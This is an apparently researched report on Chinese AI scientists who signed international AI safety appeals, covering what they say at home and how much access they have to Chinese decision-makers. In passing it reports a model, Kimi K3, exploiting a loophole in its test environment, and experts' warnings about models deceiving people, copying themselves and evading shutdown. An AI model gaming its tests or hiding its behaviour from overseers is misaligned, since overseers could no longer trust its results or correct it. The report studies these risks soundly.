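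The definition of superintelligence also varies. The statement's preamble refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks", but *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release (Hardin, 2026), refers to "most" of them. A prohibition that used "most" would take effect earlier.

The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Yao among the scientists who signed and a "Peng Zhang" among the company executives. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* lists Ya-Qin Zhang as another signatory.

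The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compares eight AI companies, and Peng Zhang of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only chief executive among them who had signed the statement. The IDAIS list for Beijing also includes him, as Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the superintelligence statement, but none of those companies' leaders had, nor had anyone from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhang asked for a rule that would bind his competitors too, and his signature doesn't oblige Z.ai to stop building models before such a rule exists.

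### Twenty-eight people

The table covers ten texts, the five appeals and the five IDAIS statements, and lists the 17 people working in China who signed at least two of them.

| Person | Institution | IDAIS statements | Pause letter | Extinction sentence | *Science* article | Global Call | Superintelligence Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua | all five | | yes | yes | yes | yes |
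| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua | all five | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice | yes | yes | | yes | unclear |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | | | yes | yes | unclear |
| Fu Ying | none listed | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | | | | | |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Beijing Academy of AI | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice | | | | | |
| Huang Tiejun | Beijing Academy of AI | Beijing | | | | yes | |
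| Wang Zhongyuan | Beijing Academy of AI | Beijing, Venice | | | | | |
| Tang Jie | Tsinghua, Zhipu | Venice | | | | yes | |
| Zhang Peng | Zhipu | Beijing | | | | | yes |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Tsinghua | | | yes | | yes | |
| He Tianxing | Tsinghua | Venice, Shanghai | | | | | |
| Yang Yaodong | Peking University | Beijing, Venice | | | | | |
| Lu Chaochao | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice, Shanghai | | | | | |
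| Gao Qiqi | Fudan University | Shanghai | | | yes | | |
| Tian Tian | RealAI | Beijing, Shanghai | | | | | |
| Brian Tse | Concordia AI | Shanghai | | | | yes | |

An empty cell is only weak evidence that a person did not sign. The Future of Life Institute and the press named only the most prominent supporters of the prohibition. Zeng Yi has publicly defended it, but they named neither him nor Xue Lan. For the London declaration, Tsinghua IIIS names only two Chinese signatories, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The records for Venice conflict. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on FAR.AI's website, lists Ya-Qin Zhang as a signatory, while IDAIS omits him from its own list but records that he attended the meeting.

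Another 11 people signed one text each, bringing the total to 28. Eight of the 28 have posts at Tsinghua and three come from the Beijing Academy of AI, together nearly two-fifths of the total. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is counted in neither group because IDAIS lists her without an institution.

The total is a minimum. It covers experts at institutions in mainland China and leaves out researchers abroad, such as Chen Xin, a doctoral student in Zurich who signed three IDAIS statements. It also leaves out people who later added themselves to the open lists, such as a professor at Guangzhou University on the Global Call's list. The Future of Life Institute, in one count, found 134,015 signatures on the Superintelligence Statement.

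### Who is missing

None of the 28 signed as a serving official of a ministry or a Party body. The closest are Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai and work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank that MIIT supervises. By contrast, an assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice, and several members of the European Parliament signed the Global Call. Chinese officials have met the scientists instead. According to IDAIS, those who heard about the red lines in March 2024 "expressed enthusiasm", but IDAIS doesn't name them, and its organisers had an interest in reporting a warm reception.

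Most of the leading developers also have nobody among the 28, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI. Li Hang, the head of research, is the only signatory from ByteDance. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed, as did both the chief executive and the chief scientist of Zhipu.

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is notably absent from the Shanghai list. He took part in the Shanghai dialogue, which his laboratory co-hosted, and three of his researchers have signed IDAIS statements. Gao Wen, who has lectured the Politburo on AI, is another notable absence from the 28.

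IDAIS meetings are small and the organisers choose who comes, so some of these people may not have been invited. Anyone could sign the Superintelligence Statement, so the absence of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's leaders is stronger evidence that they disagree with it, though they may simply avoid foreign petitions. Most signatories could neither order a halt to frontier AI nor carry one out.

### What a signature commits a person to

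Someone who signs a list of red lines can still want AI to advance as fast as possible. A prohibition on superintelligence would stop developers at a certain level of ability, even if their models had passed every safety test, until scientists and the public agreed to let them continue. That agreement might never come, so a Chinese scientist who signs the prohibition accepts that China may have to do without superintelligence indefinitely. The prohibition is therefore harder to reconcile with a national goal of world leadership in AI than a red line such as a ban on self-copying.

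The Global Call commits its signatories to less than the Beijing consensus does, because it asks governments to draw red lines without specifying them. Huang Tiejun signed both but is not among the announced supporters of the prohibition on superintelligence.

Stuart Russell, who signed the Superintelligence Statement, would object that this reads too much into the word "prohibition". In Hardin's press release he called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. On his reading, it resembles the Beijing demand that developers prove their systems safe. But the statement's second condition goes further, since the public could refuse a system that every scientist considered safe. The Beijing clause on self-improvement also brings the two appeals closer. Read strictly, it would already rule out one likely route to superintelligence,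 in which a model designs its own successor.

The Beijing signatories committed themselves to more practical detail than the supporters of the prohibition. They endorsed registration, international audits and the loss of market access for countries that failed the audits, while the prohibition's supporters did not say who would enforce it. An academic risks little in the short term by asking for a ban on something that doesn't exist yet, but mandatory registration would affect Chinese companies at once.

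A signature is also poor evidence of what a person believes. The Center for AI Safety kept its statement to one sentence because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, but people can sign such a short statement for different reasons. One signatory may expect human extinction, while another may want to stay on good terms with foreign colleagues. Repeated signing helps to distinguish these motives. Ya-Qin Zhang has signed nine texts in three years, if Venice counts, and is unlikely to have signed them all out of politeness.

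Signatories' own statements are better evidence of their views than their signatures. According to MIRI, Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council that there is a risk of AI causing human extinction in both the short and the long term. On 30 April 2026, he and Xue Lan spoke at a meeting on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026). MIRI quotes Zeng as saying, on a panel with Sanders, that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. It quotes Xue as saying on the panel that regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented" and less effective than they should be. Both men had signed the Beijing consensus and the Global Call, but on the panel Zeng was talking about the technology and Xue about diplomacy.

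## What the signatories and other Chinese experts say at home

The best-known Chinese signatories repeat their warnings to Chinese interviewers and audiences, usually in milder form. Foreign organisations published most of the appeals, and the signatures would have little bearing on Chinese policy if the signatories gave their warnings only abroad. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who signed none of the appeals, shares their concern. Few of these scientists tell a Chinese audience that AI development should slow down.

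*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a Logogram newsletter essay based largely on Chinese-language speeches and papers, gives reasons to read Chinese experts' public statements carefully. Officials sometimes tell prominent people what to say, though experts have more freedom where the leadership has not made up its mind. Some experts may talk about AI safety mainly to be seen among the world's far-sighted scientists. The essay argues that the statements are probably not meant to fool foreigners, because many come from events with an entirely Chinese audience and nobody promoted them in English.

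### Andrew Yao

Yao began mentioning AI safety in public talks around 2020 and spoke about it more often and more urgently from 2023, according to Sheehan. In July 2024, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's most prominent annual AI gathering, he and Zhou Bowen argued for an urgent shift of research effort toward safety. Gao Wen, the Peking University scientist who has lectured the Politburo, described artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, as a distant possibility.

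MIRI reports that in June 2025 Yao warned that large models would start to deceive people when they were intelligent enough, and that he wanted existential risks to be taken seriously. Deception is also a main subject of the Shanghai statement, which he signed a month later. His message at home was therefore similar to his message to foreign colleagues at that time.

He was more restrained that July in an interview with the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. According to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he thought AGI was arriving faster than expected and worried that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, has no theoretical guarantees. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting program always puts a list in the right order, but nobody can prove anything comparable about how a large language model will behave. On loss of control, Yao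 cited the opinion of "several experts" without giving a forecast of his own. In "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", he and his co-authors had written of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

The South China Morning Post reported that by December 2025 he was asking for safety standards for embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world). A Chinese standards committee could act on that request even if no one in the leadership accepted his view of extinction.

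### Zeng Yi at the United Nations and in China Daily

Zeng Yi gave his bleakest warning, about extinction, to the UN Security Council in July 2023. He added that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that giving it one might take decades. The encyclopedia entry *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)* quotes him as saying that present-day models "cannot be trusted as responsible agents". The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the *People's Daily*, published the briefing on its English-language site the next day.

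Zeng made his fullest argument in the Chinese state press in an interview with Peng Fei, a commentator at the *People's Daily*. *China Daily* published excerpts in February 2026 as *Superintelligence development*. Zeng distinguished AGI, which he regards as a tool, from superintelligence, which he compared to a living thing. He said a superintelligence would have its own consciousness and would be harder to control because people often couldn't understand what it thought or did. He also said nobody can tell in advance whether it would be kind or malevolent, and that if its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe.

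Zeng thought developers could handle familiar problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking a model, repairing it and testing it again. Developers now give AI human values mainly by having people rate a model's answers and training it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Zeng expected this method to fail with superintelligence. The excerpts do not give his reason, but people could hardly rate answers they didn't understand. He hoped instead that AI would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism of its own. Until then, he argued, developers should put safety first and keep their guardrails even where these reduce a model's abilities. He concluded that it is "better to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible situation.

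The hope that a machine will develop its own morality is the weakest part of this argument, because the machine might reach moral conclusions people would hate. The claim about consciousness is also doubtful, but Zeng doesn't need it, because a system with the wrong goals and enough ability would be dangerous whether or not it was conscious.

The interview is softer than the Security Council briefing. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the excerpts, and the prohibition on superintelligence comes up only in the editor's introduction, which calls it temporary. Zeng said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. China is one of those countries, but he never asked it to slow down, and he praised its Global AI Governance Initiative. A year earlier, in China Daily's *Zeng Yi talks about potential breakthroughs in scientific AI* (2025), he said that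 scientists were still far from AGI. That is consistent with his warnings, because if making superintelligence safe takes decades, researchers need to start long before anyone can build it.

Publication in the state press shows that a Chinese scientist is allowed to argue for slowing down, but not that the leadership agrees. China Daily is written in English, largely for foreigners, and it printed a disclaimer with the interview. Its editors may simply have wanted to present China as responsible. The same newspaper published an article in September 2025 that treated talk of existential risk as a move in international competition, and an editorial in September 2026 dismissed the American executives' proposed slowdown as a "coordinated play", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Of the three pieces, the editorial is the best guide to the newspaper's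 own position.

### Zhang Bo, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen

Zhang Bo helped establish Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978 and is one of the founders of the field in China. In a 2022 speech at the internet conference in Wuzhen (translated by Logogram), before ChatGPT was released, he said people had expected to lose control of machines only once the machines were about as intelligent as humans. "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He was talking about neural networks that behave unpredictably, and his examples of harm were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons.

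Zhang has also said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines "should be restricted and regulated". He thinks intelligence conflicts with obedience, because a machine can become intelligent only if its makers give it some freedom. If he is right, any strict rule on control would make systems less capable than they could be. Zhang has a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

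Huang Tiejun's record is the hardest to reconcile. In 2015 he wrote about a coming "superbrain" and looked forward to humanity merging into its "even more magnificent" evolution, though he admitted that people might meet angels or devils. In 2021 he co-wrote one of the earliest substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI. According to Logogram, he signed the March 2023 pause letter. In mid-2025 he claimed that the letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, which is implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models since then.

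Yet in the same interview Huang argued against slowing AI down. He said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He has also called for as much investment in managing the risks as in development, though he doubted this would happen. The Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, has not become a major source of safety research.

Zhou Bowen has backed his statements with more resources. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, following a 45-degree line on a graph with one on each axis. Developers could comply without slowing down if they did more safety research, but if that research stalled, they would have to hold back capability too. Zhou's laboratory does much of the best Chinese testing for dangerous capabilities. Its work on "safe by design" models is less convincing. Logogram found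 that the training of one of them, SafeWork-R1, did not differ fundamentally from that of an ordinary frontier model.

### Experts who play down the danger

Gao Wen was reassuring at the 2024 conference because he thinks an AI system that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities is a long way off. He can still believe what he and his co-authors wrote about such a system in a 2021 paper, apparently the one Huang worked on: without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

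Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the telecommunications and chip company Huawei, gives a similar reason. In 2026 he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the risks that American companies were debating. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks. Some evidence from China already counts against his view. An American security firm reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had exploited a loophole in its test environment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-wrote a paper that described the behaviour of AI agents as potentially "untrustworthy".

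Jie Cai, who until recently researched AI safety at Tsinghua, said most people in the local industry disregard the possibility of AI escaping control. They think the technology is still very early and focus on opportunities. Hürriyet's *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?*, a Turkish account of a New York Times report of September 2026, also quotes Liang Fang, head of AI safety and governance at Concordia AI. Liang said Chinese culture treats people as part of nature, and AI also comes from nature, so it seems more like a companion than an existential threat. This may describe a common attitude, but it cannot explain why Yao, Zeng and Zhang Bo, who share that culture, are worried. Liang's chief executive, Brian Tse, is also a signatory.

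Many Chinese researchers expect AGI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). Americans more often expect a sudden leap as software rewrites itself. If the Chinese researchers are right, people would probably see dangerous behaviour coming and have time to respond. Qian suggests that each country may believe in the path that suits its strengths. China makes robots but lacks advanced chips, whereas the United States has plenty of chips.

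That difference may be shrinking. Self-improving AI was one of the most discussed subjects at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2026. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of the model developer ModelBest, said there that AI creating AI was an inevitable sign of advanced technology, as long as human purposes remained the outermost driving force. That condition is much looser than the red line on self-improvement that scientists had agreed on at the academy's meeting two years earlier. An Bo of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore doubted that a system could improve for long without feedback from real users, according to *AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

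Company researchers can accept that AI is dangerous and still see no alternative to developing it. DIGITIMES reported that in November 2025 Chen, a DeepSeek representative, said technology companies would have to become "protectors" of society, but thought a slowdown unlikely because "everyone is trying to profit from it". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another of the experts Thompson interviewed, says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can use American work on alignment and security. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, gives the impression that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, which would give them little reason to support a ban on superintelligence.

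### Can the state always pull the plug?

Confidence in the state is another common reason for calm. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), the attitude in Beijing is that officials could cut the power, black out the internet and detain those responsible if an AI system went out of control. Afra Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, pointed out that officials can switch off an entire city's electricity grid at once. She doubted that anyone could persuade them to fear something inside a computer. The government's confidence is based on experience, since it brought the internet under control and locked down whole cities during the pandemic.

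These descriptions of how officials think come from journalists and writers. No named Chinese computer scientist in the New York Times report defends the off switch as a technical solution. An off switch would probably work against a system confined to a few known data centres in China, if officials noticed the problem in time. A model that hid its behaviour, the kind of deception Yao warns about, would give them no reason to act. Chinese companies also publish many open-weight models, which can run on servers abroad, where Beijing cannot cut the power. A system that crossed the red line on self-copying would be the hardest to switch off.

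Shutting AI systems down will also become harder. In August 2025 the government issued a plan for AI to reach more than 70 percent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). Officials could shut down a chatbot without much trouble, but they would hesitate to disconnect software that hospitals and factories relied on.

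### Do the warnings serve American interests?

Chinese media have described the American warnings as "fear marketing" by companies that want to keep their lead, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. Dong Ting of Tsinghua makes a more careful case for suspicion in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025). Dong argues that a nuclear weapon's blast can be measured, but nobody can prove whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence, so governments and companies can compete to define the danger in ways that favour them. In Dong's view, when Americans stress existential risk from frontier models, they present Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Dong applies the same analysis to Europe's emphasis on ethics and to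 China's description of AI safety as a global public good.

Dong wants solid technical research and contingency plans, and does not call the risks imaginary. But the article dismisses a unified global framework as "neither achievable nor necessary" and recommends that countries try competing forms of governance. It appeared nine days before the Global Call asked all governments to agree on red lines.

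Zhu Songchun, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had complained of a "U.S.-dominated narrative" in January 2025. He argued that American emphasis on data, computing power and chips makes other countries believe they cannot compete (Yuan, 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*). Zhu was talking about confidence and investment, and Yuan's report doesn't mention extinction. Still, people who accept his argument may be quicker to distrust American warnings about extinction.

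A company can exaggerate a real danger for profit, so a profit motive is weak evidence that the danger isn't real. American commercial interest also can't explain why Yao or Zeng would repeat the warnings in China. Chinese readers also see the warnings reported without suspicion about the motive. In September 2026, the state news site Guangming Online carried a Global Times report that three researchers at Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated into English by Cowhig, 2026). Three days later, the Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA.

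### Surveys of researchers

Speeches come from a few prominent people, and a survey could show whether their colleagues agree. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the most relevant Chinese survey, an anonymous online questionnaire that ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The paper uses "strong AI" to mean both human-level AI and superintelligence. The survey received 1,032 valid responses, about 29 percent of them from people who researched or developed AI.

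Of the participants, 68.41 percent said strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77.13 percent said it should be developed. If nearly everyone answered both questions, more than two-fifths of them must have held both views. People outside the AI field were more likely than those in it to see an existential risk.

The sample included 63 experts with honours from Chinese scientific associations or the Beijing Academy of AI. Of these, 72.13 percent saw an existential risk and 79.03 percent wanted strong AI developed. Only 4.84 percent expected AI to act with human-level autonomy by 2030. Before the first international statement, then, many senior Chinese scientists believed strong AI could threaten human existence, and many wanted to build it. Zeng and Sun wrote that preventing its development "does not align with the views of the majority".

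The survey has serious weaknesses. The researchers distributed it partly through their own WeChat contacts, and people chose whether to take part. Because the question about existential risk was yes-or-no, someone who fears a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster could give the same answer as someone who expects it. Zeng's centre asked about restraint more directly in its 2023 poll on the pause letter, but the respondents were not a sample of researchers.

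Students at China's two leading universities provide a partial view of the next generation. In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do society more good than harm. The Jamestown Foundation, the American think tank that published the survey, reports that 85.3 percent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. Students can easily be optimistic about AI and still want it regulated. The question didn't specify what the regulation should do, so the result is weak evidence of their views on red lines.

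No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask Chinese AI researchers about extinction or loss of control. Newer polls cover the general public. KPMG, an accounting firm, surveyed 47 countries in 2025 and found that 69 percent of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. In 2026 University College London called Chinese attitudes "strikingly positive", according to the South China Morning Post. The New York Times cautions that officials promote AI as a source of growth and may be silencing pessimists, and reports that censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars.

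### How representative the signatories are

Brian Tse told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks of AI but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". He has an interest in that conclusion, but it fits much of the evidence. The signatories' belief that very advanced AI could be catastrophic is typical of senior Chinese AI scientists. Gao Wen has written the same, as did most of the honoured experts in 2021.

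The signatories are less typical in treating the danger as urgent. Other Chinese experts who discuss near-term threats tend to talk about misuse. For example, Lin Yun of Shanghai Jiao Tong University expects hackers to benefit from AI before defenders do and wants countries to develop common safety standards, according to Bai (2026), in *USA e Cina si combattono su tutto, tranne che sul rischio IA*. The signatories look even more isolated in industry, where Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading AI companies had reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026.

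Probably only a small minority of the signatories support slowing down, and not all of them defend the idea at home. Zeng does so openly. Huang signed a call for a pause but later told a Chinese interviewer that the answer was better shields. If an official in Beijing asked the country's leading AI scientists for advice, many would say that superintelligence might be dangerous, but most would probably recommend more safety research and continued development rather than holding back.

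## The signatories' offices and access to decision-makers

Chinese officials ask some of the signatories for advice. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi sit on committees that advise the government, Andrew Yao has exchanged letters with Xi Jinping, and Fu Ying was once a vice minister. But none of their known posts would let them stop a company from training a model.

### Andrew Yao and the letter from Xi

Yao is dean of two Tsinghua bodies, the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the newer College of AI, and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. These are academic posts with no formal role in making policy. The profile of Yao in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) mentions no seat on a government advisory body. It does mention the Yao Class, his undergraduate programme, whose graduates have gone on to some of China's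 leading AI start-ups and laboratories. His former students may bring both his concerns and the skills to build stronger models to those companies.

Yao's best-known contact with the leadership is a letter he sent to Xi, who replied in June 2024. State media published the reply. According to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), Yao had described his 20 years of teaching and research at Tsinghua and promised to contribute to China's "great rejuvenation". In a reply of two short paragraphs, *习近平给中国科学院院士、清华大学教授姚期智的回信* (2024), Xi praised Yao for turning love of country into service and asked him to train innovative talent, bring disciplines together and help China become self-reliant in science and technology. The reply does not mention AI.

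The letter is therefore good evidence of Yao's standing, but it doesn't show that Xi agrees with him about AI. Xi had other reasons to praise him in public. As Ling reported in the South China Morning Post, Yao left the United States to teach at Tsinghua and gave up his American citizenship, which makes him a useful example for a government that wants scientists to come home. Yao responded that he was "extremely excited" and ready to do more for young talent and interdisciplinary research (Zhao, 2024, *President's reply seen as great honor for academic*).

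A letter from Yao can evidently reach Xi's office, so he could write another about loss of control. It is not publicly known whether he has. Xi's praise did not make him more guarded in public. About three weeks later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people. Singer and colleagues quote him as adding that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

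### Xue Lan at the State Council and the science ministry

Xue, a public policy scholar, has the best formal access of the five. Schwarzman College, the Tsinghua college where he is dean, lists him as a counsellor of the State Council in its biography *Lan Xue*. Caixin's conference biography, *Xue Lan*, still listed the post in 2024.

China's State Council (2014) describes the Counsellors' Office as a consultative body. Counsellors carry out research, make suggestions to the State Council's leading officials and propose changes to important draft laws. They also take part in "united front" work, the Party's effort to keep the support of influential people who are not members. A counsellor worried about frontier AI could raise that concern with very senior officials, but they would not have to act on it.

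The premier presents new counsellors with their certificates. When Li Keqiang did this for 11 counsellors in August 2020, he told government departments to study and implement the counsellors' suggestions, according to the Chinese State Council's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020). Xue was not in that group. Li's instruction gave the counsellors' advice some political weight without making it binding. He mostly asked for ideas about the economy, jobs and health care.

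Access to the State Council may also matter less than it used to. The council's influence over decisions has diminished under Xi, according to Asia Society's *What are the Policy Assignments of China's New State Council Leadership?*. But Singer and colleagues describe the council as powerful and Xue as an important outside adviser to it. Both descriptions can be right, since the council still directs the ministries while Xi and the Party leadership make the biggest decisions. For a change as large as a limit on frontier AI, Xue would probably have to convince the premier, who would then have to convince Xi.

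Xue is also co-convener of a State Council panel on public administration. This title is less relevant than it sounds, because the panel belongs to the Academic Degrees Committee and deals with public administration as an academic discipline.

His other important post is chair of the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which issued the non-binding ethical norms of 2021. Singer and colleagues refer to his chairmanship in the past tense, but Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), a biography from July, still lists him as its director. The ministry set up its AI advisory committees while it was the lead agency for AI, from 2017 to early 2020. According to the Carnegie Endowment, CAC then took over and the science ministry became "clearly secondary". Xue therefore has direct access to science officials, who would have to pass his advice on to CAC.

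He also has a public platform. In late July 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published an interview with him about the risks of AI and China's responsibility for governing it, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs. The paper would hardly have published it if the leadership considered him unreliable.

### Zeng Yi's committees and his Beijing institute

Zeng has far more posts than the other signatories. He lists about 20 in BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, nearly half of them with foreign or international organisations such as UNESCO and the World Health Organization. A few of the appointments have ended.

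Four of the Chinese posts could matter for policy:

- He has been a member of the science ministry's AI governance committee, the one Xue chairs, since 2019.
- He has sat on the AI committee of the national commission for science and technology ethics since 2020.
- At the Chinese Academy of Sciences, his employer, he has chaired the ethics committee for information technology and AI since 2021.
- He has been deputy chair of the governance committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance since 2021.

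The alliance probably brings Zeng closest to the companies. MIIT guides it, and according to Singer and colleagues, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed its safety commitments. The commitments are voluntary, and BrainCog's list doesn't show whether Zeng helped write them. The three other bodies deal mainly in principles and research ethics, and companies can legally ignore their advice on frontier AI.

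Zeng also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Singer and colleagues describe it as an AI safety institute for the municipality of Beijing, which has the same rank as a province, and say it appears to test Chinese models for safety. Directing the institute is a more practical position than a committee seat because a test can produce a result that officials didn't expect. If Zeng's staff found that a model could copy itself to another computer, they could show regulators that result, which would be stronger evidence than a signed statement.

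But Singer and colleagues mention no power to block a model's release. CAC has more control, because developers file their generative AI services with it. The Carnegie Endowment counted 238 filings in 2024, up from 64 the year before, and found that CAC's compliance audits focused on how models answer politically sensitive questions. Zeng's institute could find a dangerous ability in a model that had passed those audits, and CAC would then have to decide whether to act on the finding.

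### Fu Ying and Ya-Qin Zhang

Fu Ying is a former diplomat, not a scientist. She served as a vice minister in the foreign ministry, and Singer and colleagues note that few women have risen higher there. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks for years. Neither her former rank nor her current post gives her authority over the ministry, though she presumably still knows many of the people who run it.

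As a retired vice minister, she knows better than most professors what the government will tolerate, so her signature on three IDAIS statements suggests that officials had no serious objection to them. It is much weaker evidence that the science in them is right. In 2019 she led the drafting of a set of AI principles that included the ambiguous phrase "safe/secure and controllable".

Fu doesn't share all of her co-signatories' views. In a February 2025 article, she disputed Yoshua Bengio's warnings about open-source models. She accepted that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find problems. An official who asked her about AI safety might hear both strong support for international cooperation and a defence of open models.

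Of the five, Ya-Qin Zhang has the least government experience on record. He is a former president of Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, and was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific assessment that Bengio leads. None of these is a Chinese government post. He may well know officials from his years in business, but any such contacts are private.

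Of the five, only Zhang and Yao are known to have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Neither is known to sit on a government committee, whereas Xue and Zeng both do. People with official posts may be more careful about which foreign appeals they join, but five people are too few to establish that.

### The meeting with officials in March 2024

The signatories' best-documented meeting with officials took place on 11 March 2024, the second day of the Beijing dialogue, at a hotel beside the Summer Palace. According to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads and discussed existential risk with them. The release reports that the officials were enthusiastic but doesn't give their names, ministries or ranks. "Senior" could mean a vice minister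 or the head of a bureau, a difference that matters in judging the signatories' access to decision-makers.

The discussion focused on the need for international cooperation. This was the easiest part of the statement for an official to welcome, because it fitted existing Chinese diplomacy and required nothing of Chinese developers. The release includes no report of anyone promising to register training runs or write a red line into a regulation. Bengio called the dialogue "an extraordinary opportunity" to bring Chinese and Western experts together and said leading AI countries need to collaborate, but he didn't describe the officials' reaction in his published comment.

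Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, is the only company head named in the release, and he did not sign the Beijing consensus. Eleven months later his company joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international scheme in which developers promise to define risk thresholds and act when a model reaches them. The meeting may have helped to persuade him. But another Chinese developer, MiniMax, also joined around the Paris summit of February 2025, and Zhipu had joined earlier, so a general wish to take part in the scheme would explain his decision just as well.

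After the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, the scientists again presented their statement to senior officials and technology executives. Officials were evidently still willing to listen after scientists had begun to write that existing systems were already undermining human control.

### The Politburo's lecturers

The Politburo has held two collective study sessions on AI. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at the first, in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University at the second, in April 2025. Neither is among the 28 known signatories.

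Yao would have been an obvious choice to lecture at the second session, since he had the Turing Award, a letter from Xi and a long record of explaining AI to non-specialists. Instead, scientists outside the group gave both of the AI lectures that China's top leaders attended. This doesn't prove that the leadership wanted to avoid Yao's warnings, because the second session also dealt with developing the technology and a lecturer may be chosen for many reasons.

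Non-signatories can hold similar views. Gao co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI. The paper appeared about three years after his lecture, so it is not evidence of what he told the Politburo.

Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders of CnAISDA, the network that Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng helped to build, may be influencing Xi's thinking. They point to the official summary of the April 2025 Politburo session, which warned of unprecedented risks. But the lecturer at that session was not a signatory, so the warning is less direct evidence of the signatories' influence than it first appears, though they could have reached the officials who prepared the session by other routes.

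### Founders, ministry institutes and the security ministry

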